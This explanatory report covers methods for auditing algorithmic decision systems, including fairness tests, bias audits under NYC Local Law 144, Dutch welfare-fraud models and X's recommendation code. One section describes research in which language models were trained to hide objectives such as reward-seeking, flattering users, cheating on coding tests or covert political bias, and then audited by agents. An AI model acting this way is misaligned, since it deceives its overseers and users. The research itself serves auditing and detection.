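Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, tested a rule that can also stop the audit with a finding of compliance. They allowed a gap of up to 5 percentage points. After each query, the test compares how likely the results are under the best-fitting explanation with a larger gap and under the best-fitting explanation without one. It reports a violation if the first explanation makes the results at least 16 times as likely as the second does, and compliance if the second makes them at least about 4.75 times as likely as the first. If neither happens within 4,000 queries, or before the test cases run out, the result is inconclusive.

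The method was tested on small neural networks that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, using two standard datasets, ACS and Adult. The table compares its results over 20 runs, for one network from each dataset, with those of a fixed test that used 4,000 queries (3,362 in the last row).

| Dataset and measure | True gap between men and women | Average queries with early stopping | Correct verdicts with early stopping | Correct verdicts with the fixed test |
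|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, selection rate | 17.2 points | 191 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| ACS, selection rate | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| ACS, false negative rate | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 14 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Adult, false negative rate | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The saving in the first row looks large partly because detecting a gap that size doesn't require 4,000 queries. In the last row the gap was only slightly above the limit, and 16 of the 20 runs ended without a verdict. None of the runs in the table reached the wrong verdict, though early stopping produced a few false alarms on another network. Access to the network's raw scores cut the average number of queries for the ACS selection rate from 2,349 to 708, but the test then compares average scores instead of decisions. Pitsiorlas and colleagues don't claim that their stopping thresholds guarantee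 any particular error rate.

An auditor can also use earlier answers to choose her next query. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) developed such a method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditing), in *Audit Me If You Can*. In one test, they measured how often a filter that scores comments for toxicity gave a toxic comment a higher score than a harmless one, and how much this rate differed between comments about two groups.

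The auditor submits a small batch of comments and records the scores. She then trains two stand-in models that roughly reproduce those scores, one with the largest possible difference between the groups and the other with the smallest. If the stand-ins are good enough, the true difference should lie between their estimates. She then submits the comments on which the stand-ins disagree most, since those scores should narrow the range fastest. She repeats this until the range is small enough for her purpose.

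The researchers had deliberately biased the toxicity filter. BAFA estimated its gap to within an average error of 0.02 after 144 queries, while random sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. They also tested GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial language model, on inferring people's occupations from short biographies. There, BAFA reached the same accuracy after 340 queries, while random sampling needed 1,748. With an allowed error of 0.05, the difference on the biographies was much smaller, at 148 queries against 212.

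BAFA needs a large pool of realistic cases, about 50,000 in each of these tests, and the auditor must know the correct answer and the group for each. She also needs enough computing power to keep retraining the stand-ins. If they imitate the audited system badly, the true gap may fall outside their range, which happened more often with GPT-4.1-mini than with the filter. Hartmann and colleagues warn that even a narrow range covers only one measure at one moment. Because the auditor no longer chooses her cases at random, she can't use them to calculate the zero-failure bound.

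### A language model as auditor

These methods all measure something the auditor has already decided to look for. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (November 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, the more open task of describing medical prediction models that it could only query and listing their problems. The prediction models used 25 facts about a stroke patient to predict either death or a combined outcome of death or dependency within about six months.

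The researchers trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial and made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients. Another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, so that older patients might appear safer than younger ones. In the third, the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary point, such as a particular blood pressure. Most of these flaws were large. For example, the model would predict a risk of about 27% for a patient in an underestimated subgroup when it should have predicted 50%.

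Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which ones had flaws. Before the audits, Liu and Yang set the rules for judging its answers, and a program applied them. Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the researchers counted the 72 runs as 24 independent results, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%.

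One flaw affected only the 1% of patients who were unconscious, and Astra found it every time. A random sample of 100 patients would have more than a one-in-three chance of including no unconscious patients, but an auditor who writes her own queries can invent as many as she needs.

But Astra also raised many false alarms. The program could check 1,089 of the problems it reported, and 60% failed the check. Most of these were real features of the models that were too small to count or affected only some patients, but 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. When Astra found a planted flaw, it nearly always listed it first, but this wouldn't help a hospital that didn't know whether its model was flawed, because Astra also listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on clean models.

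Liu and Yang also gave Astra the weights of two neural networks. Its descriptions then accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, only slightly more than the 94.7% from queries alone. But neither network had a planted flaw, so the comparison doesn't show whether access to the weights would help an auditor find one.

A model can be described accurately and still be wrong about patients. Astra identified 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, such as two symptoms that together raised the risk more than expected. Only 11% of them held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of relationships the researchers generated at random.

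Astra had several advantages that an outside auditor might lack. It received precise risk scores, it could submit many invented patients at once, and its instructions named the three kinds of flaw to look for. A simple script that Liu and Yang wrote to check for those three kinds found all 24 flaws. The study doesn't show how well either would have detected a kind of flaw that wasn't specified in advance.

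The flaw that Astra missed in all three runs was the smallest of the reversed risk factors, a disorder of visual and spatial awareness. A hospital that asked for a second and third audit would therefore have learned nothing more. Yet anyone who suspected the flaw could have demonstrated it by submitting two invented patients who differed only in that disorder. An auditor can use queries to prove that a fault exists, and a random sample to show that a failure is probably uncommon among similar cases, provided the company answers with the system it really uses. But proving that a system has no faults this way would require testing every input.

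## Auditing from the decision-maker's own records

An employer's records show how its hiring tool treated real applicants. But the employer keeps those records, so the auditor has to check them before calculating anything.

### Checking the file

The auditor first needs a list of everyone the tool assessed. An employer acting in good faith might still leave out people who withdrew, or count someone who applied three times as three people. The auditor should export the list from the hiring system herself if she can, and decide how to treat withdrawals and repeat applications before she sees any results.

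The auditor should compare the employer's list of applicants with a count from somebody else, such as a vendor that charges for each applicant its tool scores. Suppose the list contains 5,000 men, of whom the tool selected 2,500, and 4,400 women, of whom it selected 1,980. The impact ratio is 0.90. But the vendor billed the employer for 10,000 applicants, so 600 are missing from the list. If they were all women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would fall from 45% to 39.6% and the impact ratio to 0.79, just below four-fifths.

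She can also take, say, 60 confirmation emails at random from the mail server and search the file for each applicant. If she finds all 60, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 5% of applicants are missing, by the same arithmetic as the accountant's ledger sample. Sampling from the file itself wouldn't work, because the missing people aren't in it.

Tables that describe the same people should also agree with each other. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which sets the rules for the city's required audits of hiring tools, includes an invented example that fails this check. The table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants, 204 of them selected, but the table by race and sex lists 395, with 172 selected. The 13 extra applicants might be people of unknown sex, but they can't account for 32 extra selections. The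 first table gives Hispanic applicants an impact ratio of 0.97, while the counts in the second would give them 0.84. An auditor who found this in a real file would have to check the individual records.

Finally, the auditor has to find out how the employer learned each applicant's sex and race. Applicants may have stated them on a form, or a recruiter may have guessed. Some employers might record them only for people they hire. Everyone with a recorded sex would then have been hired, so the selection rates for men and women would both be 100% and the impact ratio would be 1, however badly the tool treated women.

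### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, one of the first US laws on AI in employment, forbids employers to use certain hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has carried out a "bias audit" within the past year. The city's rules took effect in July 2023, but state auditors later called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

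The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling or similar techniques to score, rank or classify applicants. It applies only if the employer uses the result alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If a company gives the tool's score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and experience 20%, the tool appears to fall outside the law.

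For a tool that selects or classifies applicants, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate. For a tool that scores them, she calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group scoring above the median for all applicants. In both cases, she divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. She has to compare the sexes, the racial and ethnic categories used in federal employment reports, and every combination of the two.

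The median score may have little to do with how an employer uses the scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, which gives an impact ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the ratio is 0.33.

The auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as she explains why and still reports its numbers. In the department's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. The exception lets auditors avoid publishing ratios that a single selection can change this much, but it can also leave the smallest groups without a ratio year after year.

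Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use. If there isn't enough for a "statistically significant" audit, they may use test data instead. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that the city hasn't defined statistical significance or set requirements for test data.

The law also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer must publish a summary of the results, but it could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. It might still face a discrimination claim. In December 2025, New York State wrote into its human rights law that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even without intent to discriminate, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains.

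### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), tried to collect every audit published under the law from July 2023 to early November 2024. They knew of no public collection kept by the city, so they spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, auditors' websites and the wider web. Some employers or auditors had overwritten an old audit by posting a new one at the same web address. The researchers began saving permanent copies, but still had to drop one report that disappeared before they saved it.

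Researchers found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one kind of position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit. This doesn't prove that the others broke the law, because employers have wide latitude to decide whether the law covers their tools.

Of the audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The researchers also counted each tool's results by sex, by race and by both together as separate sets, and 23% of these sets included such a ratio. None of the low ratios came from comparing applicants by sex alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The others showed no clear pattern.

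In an earlier, smaller collection that Gerchick and colleagues cite, 96% of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. This makes the tools look better, but the two findings are compatible because one audit can report more than 20 ratios. If each of 20 independent ratios had a 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit would have a 56% chance of including at least one such ratio. Readers therefore need to know whether a percentage refers to ratios or to audits.

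The ratios also didn't always mean what a reader would expect. Under the city's definition, no ratio can exceed 1, yet 54% of audits included a ratio above 1 because their auditors hadn't divided by the highest group's rate. One tool looked for plagiarism, so a high selection rate was bad for applicants.

About 16% of the reports used test data, and in another 9% the researchers couldn't tell what kind of data the auditor had used. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random. Such scores don't depend on sex or race, so apart from chance differences, the groups will look equal even if the tool treats them unequally. Another audit's test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

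The other 75% used historical data, often pooled from several employers. An employer may rely on a pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one employer, and 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women at other companies. The first employer's impact ratio is 0.6. In the pooled data, the tool selects 500 of 1,000 men and 480 of 1,000 women, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.96.

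Companies that pool their data for an audit don't need to be hiring for the same kind of job. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its published audit contained. They also found identical figures in reports posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and other companies that used tools from the vendor HireVue. The figures probably came from the same analyses, which the rules on pooling may well allow. But a job applicant couldn't learn from JetBlue's report how the company's own use of the tool affected people like her.

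### Applicants with no recorded sex or race

In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the sex or race of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The city requires auditors to report the number of these applicants but leave them out of the calculations.

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, so the impact ratio is 0.90. Another 200 people apply without giving their sex, and the tool selects 60 of them. The table shows how the comparison changes with different assumptions about the sex of these 200 applicants.

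| Assumption about the 200 people | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 200 of 400 (50%) | 180 of 400 (45%) | 0.90 |
| The 60 selected were men and the 140 rejected were women | 260 of 460 (56.5%) | 180 of 540 (33.3%) | 0.59 |
| Half were men, and the tool selected 30 of each sex | 230 of 500 (46%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 0.91 |
| Half were men, and the tool selected 45 men and 15 women | 245 of 500 (49%) | 195 of 500 (39%) | 0.796 |
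| The 60 selected were women and the 140 rejected were men | 200 of 540 (37%) | 240 of 460 (52.2%) | 1.41 |

The second and last rows are the bounds, the lowest and highest values the data allow. Because the last figure is above 1, the auditor can't tell from the records which sex the tool favoured. Neither extreme is likely, but the auditor can't assume that the 200 people resemble the others, because the tool selected 30% of them and 47.5% of everyone else.

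She can also calculate how unequally the tool must have treated these people for her conclusion to change. If half of them were men, the overall ratio would fall below 0.8 only if the tool had selected at least 45 of the 100 men and at most 15 of the 100 women. That gap is much larger than the one she can see among the other applicants. She could reasonably report that the ratio is probably above 0.8 if the missing group was evenly split between men and women, and give the bounds for readers who doubt this.

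More information would narrow the range. For instance, the employer might be able to ask the 60 selected applicants for their sex. If 30 were women, the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.59 to 0.69. The city doesn't let auditors infer an applicant's sex or race, for example from a name. But it describes the required calculations as a minimum, so an auditor could also publish the lowest and highest possible ratios.

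Gerchick and colleagues calculated bounds for the published audits that disclosed how many people were missing. The law doesn't require auditors to report how many of those people the tool selected, so the researchers allowed for everything from none to all. They took each group in turn and assumed that every missing applicant belonged to it:

selected/(applicants + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing)/(applicants + missing)

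For the women in the example, this gives a selection rate between 30% (180/600) and 63% (380/600). Dividing by the men's known rate of 50% gives a ratio between 0.60 and 1.27. This range is narrower than the one in the table because the method varies only one group's rate at a time.

By this method, 70% of the published impact ratios could have been below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the figure fell to 28%, though they doubt this assumption holds in practice. Both percentages show how often an auditor couldn't rule out a violation of the four-fifths rule, not how many tools violate it. For the smallest groups, such as Native Hawaiians, even a little missing data meant the ratio could have been almost anything.

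### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Even complete records of past decisions can be a poor guide to how a system will treat new cases, as Amsterdam found with a model called Smart Check. The city wanted it to flag welfare applications that might contain mistakes, so that staff could investigate fewer people and find more errors among them. Three newsrooms reported on the project in June 2025, and their accounts include *Inside Amsterdam’s high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) and a detailed analysis by Lighthouse Reports, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

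The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about the applicant and her behaviour, not including her sex or ethnic background. A score above 0.56 sent the application to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit her home. The city took the risk of bias seriously. *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, shows that the city completed several impact assessments.

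The city trained the model on past investigations. More than half of these cases were labeled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had been flagging only about 7% of welfare recipients. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

The city then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts investigated the flagged applications again, without any consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were right. The city had chosen to compare groups by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. People without Dutch citizenship were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

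To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data contained 100 applicants of each background, and 60 of the non-Western applicants and 40 of the Western ones were labeled "investigation worthy". If each of those 60 non-Western applicants counts as five-sixths of a case and each of the other 40 as one and a quarter, both groups add up to 50. Swapping the two weights for Western applicants also gives 50 labeled and 50 unlabeled cases. Using other facts as stand-ins for nationality then does less to improve the model's accuracy in training.

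On the historical applications, the correction made the share of people wrongly flagged almost the same for Western and non-Western applicants. But the city hadn't tried to correct other differences, and by another measure the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

The city then used the corrected model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also mostly increased the number of investigations and barely improved how often they found a problem. In late November the city announced it was shelving the project.

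Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was probably too low, which would be unsurprising for a model trained on data in which more than half the cases deserved investigation. The city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The pilot lasted only three months, so chance may have contributed, or the new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones. The city also couldn't compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had entirely replaced their screening. If caseworkers had screened a random half of the applications, the city could have made a fair comparison.

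Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from sharing individual records with the journalists at Lighthouse, so the city ran the tests for their audit itself and returned totals for each group. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the figures, and they largely matched the city's internal reports. But the city couldn't reproduce all of its earlier results. It could no longer recreate the split between training and test data, and its new figures for the corrected model differed from its published ones by more than rounding could explain. An auditor should therefore ask for the exact data, model and test program to be kept from the start, since even a cooperative organisation may be unable to reconstruct them later.

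### People who are missing because of past practice

Records of investigations can also give a false picture of people who weren't investigated. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 welfare applications, and 70 applications in each group contain mistakes. In the first group, caseworkers investigate only the 50 most suspicious applications and find mistakes in 40. In the second, they act on weaker suspicions, investigate 120 applications and find mistakes in 60. The records would show error rates of 80% and 50%, although the real rate is 7% in both groups. A model trained on these records could learn to treat the first group as riskier because caseworkers needed stronger suspicions before investigating it.

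Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam. Under the old process, non-Dutch applicants appear to have been less likely than Dutch ones to face a mistaken investigation, yet the first model, trained on past investigations, wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. Lighthouse's figures don't establish that this was the cause. To find out, the city would have needed to check a random sample of applications. Such a sample would include people nobody suspects, so the checks should be the least intrusive that can reveal a mistake.

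People who never applied are harder still to count. Someone entitled to welfare who didn't apply for fear of an investigation would not appear in Amsterdam's records. Employers can also influence who applies, as researchers showed by buying job ads on Facebook. New York's law covers only people who have applied for a specific position, and the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms that the law doesn't apply when a tool searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply.

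Suppose a tool invites 900 men and 100 women to apply for a job from a résumé bank containing equal numbers of each. They all apply, and a second tool selects half the men and half the women. An audit of the second tool would correctly report an impact ratio of 1, even though the employer is now considering 450 men and 50 women. To find the disparity, the auditor would need the records of everyone in the bank, including the people the first tool never invited.

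## Inspecting code and model internals

A résumé bank's records can show that a tool invited nine men for every woman, but not necessarily why. To find out, an auditor might ask for the source code, the trained model and its training data. With these, she could answer many questions that queries and records leave open. Some would remain out of reach, partly because, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, no general procedure can determine whether any given program will eventually stop.

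### Reading a program and running it

Static analysis means examining a program without running it. An auditor, or a tool she uses, might list every fact the program reads about an applicant and trace which ones can affect the score. If a line of code deducts 20 points for certain postcodes, she can find it by reading the code, even if the deduction rarely applies.

Dynamic analysis means running the program and observing what it does. An auditor with her own copy of the program can score a million invented applicants, look at the intermediate results and change one part at a time, but she learns only how the program behaves in the runs she tries.

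An auditor often needs more than the code. If an employer keeps its list of postcodes in a separate file that it updates every month, the code shows that some postcodes lose 20 points, but not which ones. To find out, the auditor has to get the file or run the program with the file in place.

Reading the code is less informative when the system uses machine learning. The code that runs a trained model may do little more than multiply an applicant's details by weights and add up the results, and it would look the same whether or not the model penalised women. Any such penalty would be in the weights, which a developer can withhold while publishing all of the code.

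### Why no tool can check every program

Desai and Kroll's 2017 article, "Trust But Verify", uses the halting problem as part of its case against relying on disclosure. The problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program.

The proof is by contradiction. If a checker were always right, a programmer could write a program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then runs forever if the checker predicts that the program would stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it would run forever. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker is wrong.

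The same limit applies to questions that matter to auditors. For example, no tool can determine, for every program, whether it would ever reject an applicant for being a woman. Given any program that might or might not stop, someone could write a hiring program that first runs it, ignores the result and then rejects every woman. The hiring program rejects women exactly when the program inside it stops, so a tool that could always detect such rejection would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

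Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, shows that no method can answer a question about what a program computes for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text. An auditor can easily check whether the word "sex" appears in the code, but no method can determine for every program whether sex affects the result. Desai and Kroll conclude that even full disclosure can't give regulators a general test for forbidden behaviour.

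### What the theorems leave possible

The theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but an auditor usually has only one program to check, and she may well be able to prove what she needs to know about it.

A tool can also get around the theorems by sometimes giving no verdict. For example, it might approve a program only if it can trace every step from the applicant's details to the score and none of them uses sex. It would not approve a harmless program that added a point for women and then subtracted it. But if built correctly, it would never approve a program in which sex changed the score.

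Some decision systems are simple enough to check completely. Suppose a benefits agency uses this decision tree to choose whom to investigate:

1. Has the claimant's income changed in the past year? If not, don't investigate.
2. If it has, did she move house in the past year? If so, investigate.
3. If she didn't move, is she under 27? If so, investigate. If not, don't.

The tree has only four paths, so an auditor can check them all in a minute, even if there are a million claimants. She can prove that the tree never selects anyone whose income stayed the same. She can also prove that age sometimes decides the outcome, because if a claimant's income changed and they didn't move, the agency would investigate them at 26 but not at 27. The tree doesn't show how many claimants are in that position, or whether the people it selects have done anything wrong.

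Neural networks are much harder to check. In a common design, each unit in the hidden layers either passes on a number or outputs zero. Once the auditor knows which units output zero, they can check the rest of the calculation with standard algebra. But 30 units allow about a billion on-off patterns, and 300 allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A computer could in principle try every pattern, so the obstacle is computing time rather than the limit Turing proved. Verification software can rule out many patterns at once, but nobody knows a method that stays fast on every network of this kind.

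Claims about a language model's behavior are also hard to state precisely enough to prove. "The score never depends on sex" is easy to express mathematically, but to prove that "the model never helps anyone build a weapon", someone would first have to define "help".

### Whether systems have to be inscrutable

In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) calls algorithms "fundamentally understandable pieces of technology", which people build or operate for a purpose. He argues that systems are often opaque because of choices made by the people who control them.

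*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* notes that many decision systems use relatively simple models such as decision trees, and *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* adds that companies can keep even these secret for commercial reasons. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) describes a Michigan system that wrongly denied unemployment benefits to tens of thousands of people. Ten years after its launch, a lawyer who had represented some of them still didn't know whether he had seen the actual algorithm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US nonprofit, obtained government contracts that required tests of another fraud detector, but when it asked for the results, agencies stalled or called them confidential.

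Kroll's argument fits these systems well, since the agencies' refusals had nothing to do with mathematics. It fits large neural networks less well, because a company can have every weight of a language model and still not know why the model gave a particular answer. *Transparency as design publicity* suggests that the debate mostly depends on what people mean by "explaining the model". Even a company that can't explain an answer can usually explain what it trained the model to do and how it tested the model.

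### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Investigators visited some recipients' homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes. In March 2023, Lighthouse Reports and the magazine Wired published an investigation based on the model itself.

Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that getting the model took nearly two years. The journalists sent requests to governments across Europe, and only Rotterdam gave them both the code and the trained model. The city refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent charts of each variable instead. But the file that displayed the charts also contained the data, row by row, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city later said this should not have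 happened and asked the journalists to delete the data, but they decided to keep it until they had published.

The model combined 500 small decision trees, each with up to nine questions, into a risk score between 0 and 1. It used 315 facts about each person, too many to test every combination, so the journalists changed a few at a time. To isolate the effect of sex, they made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman, and ran the model on both. They counted a score as high if it would have been in the top tenth of scores for the original data. The same people were 1.25 times as likely to get a high score when listed as women as when listed as men.

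In the unaltered data, women's scores averaged only 0.01 higher than men's. When the journalists changed only sex, the difference grew to almost 0.02, so other facts about the real women must have partly offset the penalty. Parents, by contrast, were over-represented among high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7, but the factor fell to 1.09 when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else. Much of the original difference apparently came from other things that parents had in common, such as having been in a relationship. An auditor with only the scores and records could have calculated the 1.7 but would have struggled to separate its causes.

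Braun and colleagues also constructed whole profiles. When the journalists gave everyone the profile of a migrant mother, the model was more than five times as likely to assign a high score as when they gave everyone the profile of a single Dutch man.

The journalists learned other things just by reading the files:

- The inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's physical appearance.
- About 20 inputs concerned language, which can stand in for ethnicity.
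- Age affected the score more than anything else, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880.
- The city's code contained a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, and the city confirmed that it hadn't used it.

The city did carry out other checks, which found bias that it couldn't remove, and it suspended the model in 2021.

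The training data didn't include the results of past investigations, so the journalists couldn't calculate false positive rates. They could show that the model gave women higher scores, but not that it was wrong about women more often. Some of the people they invented also had unlikely combinations of traits, such as being over 60 with a young child.

The absolute numbers are less certain than the comparisons between groups. Around half the people in the training data had a record of some violation, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients, so scores in the training data were unusually high. With a cut-off based on that data, the model flagged 26% of the people whose data the journalists had changed to make them migrant mothers. With an estimate of the city's real cut-off, it flagged nearly half. The results apply only to the version from 2020 and 2021, because the city retrained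 the model every year. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

### X's published code

When the social network X first published code from its recommendation system in March 2023, its owner, Elon Musk, claimed that anyone could determine "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer published an audit of a later release, from September 2025. Such audits are rare, and a review they cite found that only one of 176 algorithm audits was based on reading source code.

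The release contained about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read in full. Bekavac and Mayer started with the code that assembles a user's timeline and traced each decision back until they had explained it or reached something that X hadn't released.

The code X released shows some rules completely. For example, the main ranking system drops every post more than 48 hours old. But the release doesn't show how X orders the remaining posts. A model called Navi predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it or engage with it in some other way, and the code combines these predictions using a set of weights. The release doesn't include Navi, and it sets all 30 weights to zero. With those weights, every post would get the same basic score, so X evidently uses other values.

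The audit found 13 places where the code depends on a model, service, list of labels or setting that X left out of the release. For instance, the release includes a filter that can remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as spam. The release doesn't include Grok's instructions or X's definition of spam, so an auditor can't check whether the filter removes legitimate posts.

In 2023, X's code boosted posts by people who paid for a blue checkmark, multiplying the posts' scores by four for the author's followers and by two for other users. The 2025 system no longer does this, but it still sends Navi data on whether an author has a checkmark. Without access to Navi, nobody outside X can tell whether paying still brings a larger audience.

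Grok can also label a post as politically left, right or neutral. X's engineers wrote in a code comment that this "does not affect the recommendations", and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. But the system can record how many posts of each kind it showed a particular user, and the release doesn't show what X does with those records.

X had also left parts of its 2023 system in the release, though the new system doesn't use them. This old code refers to 36 settings missing from the release, and an auditor could easily have mistaken these for more dead ends. One of the settings let posts by verified authors skip a test that other posts had to pass before reaching people who didn't follow the author. An auditor who hadn't checked which code the new system runs might have reported that X still gave verified authors this advantage.

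Bekavac and Mayer can describe only what X published, and they don't know which settings X used in practice. They didn't analyse the rewritten system that X released in January 2026. Musk's claim still doesn't hold for the 2025 release, because nobody can predict the order of posts without the ranking model and its weights.

The audit is more useful for deciding what to request from X. A researcher with data access under the EU's Digital Services Act could ask X to score matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off. She would need the Grok labels X had stored, because running Grok again on the same post might produce a different label.

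### Searching for a hidden objective

Reading the code helps even less with a language model, because its behaviour depends on billions of weights. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested how well auditors could investigate such a model. They trained a model to seek high scores from its developers' grading system at the expense of what the scores were meant to measure, and to hide this objective. They then asked four teams that did not know the objective to find it.

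*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams succeeded. The team that failed could only query the model, whereas the successful team that Goyal and colleagues mention had the weights and the training data. This suggests that deeper access helps, but one failure is weak evidence because the teams may also have differed in skill. The comparison also doesn't show whether the weights or the data made the difference.

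Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison by using an AI agent as the auditor. They created 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It could then make ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

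The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat interface and 58% with its best tool. That tool used a second language model to write the openings of many different texts, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. This sometimes revealed things the model had learned to hide when answering a user. The method is black-box, but an ordinary chat customer couldn't use it.

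Tools for examining the model's internals helped less. They raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on those with the strongest training against confession. One tool altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but this often led it to report faults it didn't have. The agent then wasted time investigating them, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

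Even accurate evidence wasn't always enough. One version cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the tests it had seen. A tool that picks out recognisable concepts in a model's activations found one related to the format of programming problems, but the agent didn't work out what this meant. The same tool helped more on a version with a hidden bias against AI regulation, raising the agent's successes from one of 16 runs to eight, but two black-box tools raised them to 15.

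The agent never had access to the training data, so these results contradict the ones from 2025 less directly than they might seem to. They do show that an auditor with the weights may learn less than one with a better way of asking questions. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that real problems may be harder to find than the ones they planted, which came from narrow training and may have left clearer traces. Even with ten guesses, the agent's average success rate on the hardest group of models was only 22.2%, so when such an agent finds no problem in a model, that is weak evidence that none exists.

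### From code to decisions

Reading the code sometimes lets an auditor prove a claim that she could never establish with queries. Suppose the code shows that a hiring tool reads only twelve fields from an application form, and that none of them contains the applicant's name, sex or any free text. The auditor can then be certain that changing an applicant's stated sex will never change the score.

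But one of the twelve fields is the length of any career break, for which the code deducts points. Last year, the tool selected 400 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.75. When the auditor runs it again on the same applicants without the deduction, it selects 410 men and 370 women, a ratio of 0.90. The deduction therefore accounts for six of the ten percentage points between the groups.

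Removing a field for career breaks is easy with a simple scoring formula. With a trained model, the developer would have to retrain the model afterwards, and it might then give more weight to something related, such as part-time work. The code also can't show whether people who have taken career breaks do the job worse. To find out, the auditor would need records of how they performed after the employer hired them.

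Her proof that the tool doesn't read the sex field also covers only the copy she read. The employer could be screening applicants with a different version that does read it, unless the employer fixed that copy in advance with a commitment, a cryptographic record that would reveal any later change.

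## Proving that the audited system is the one in use

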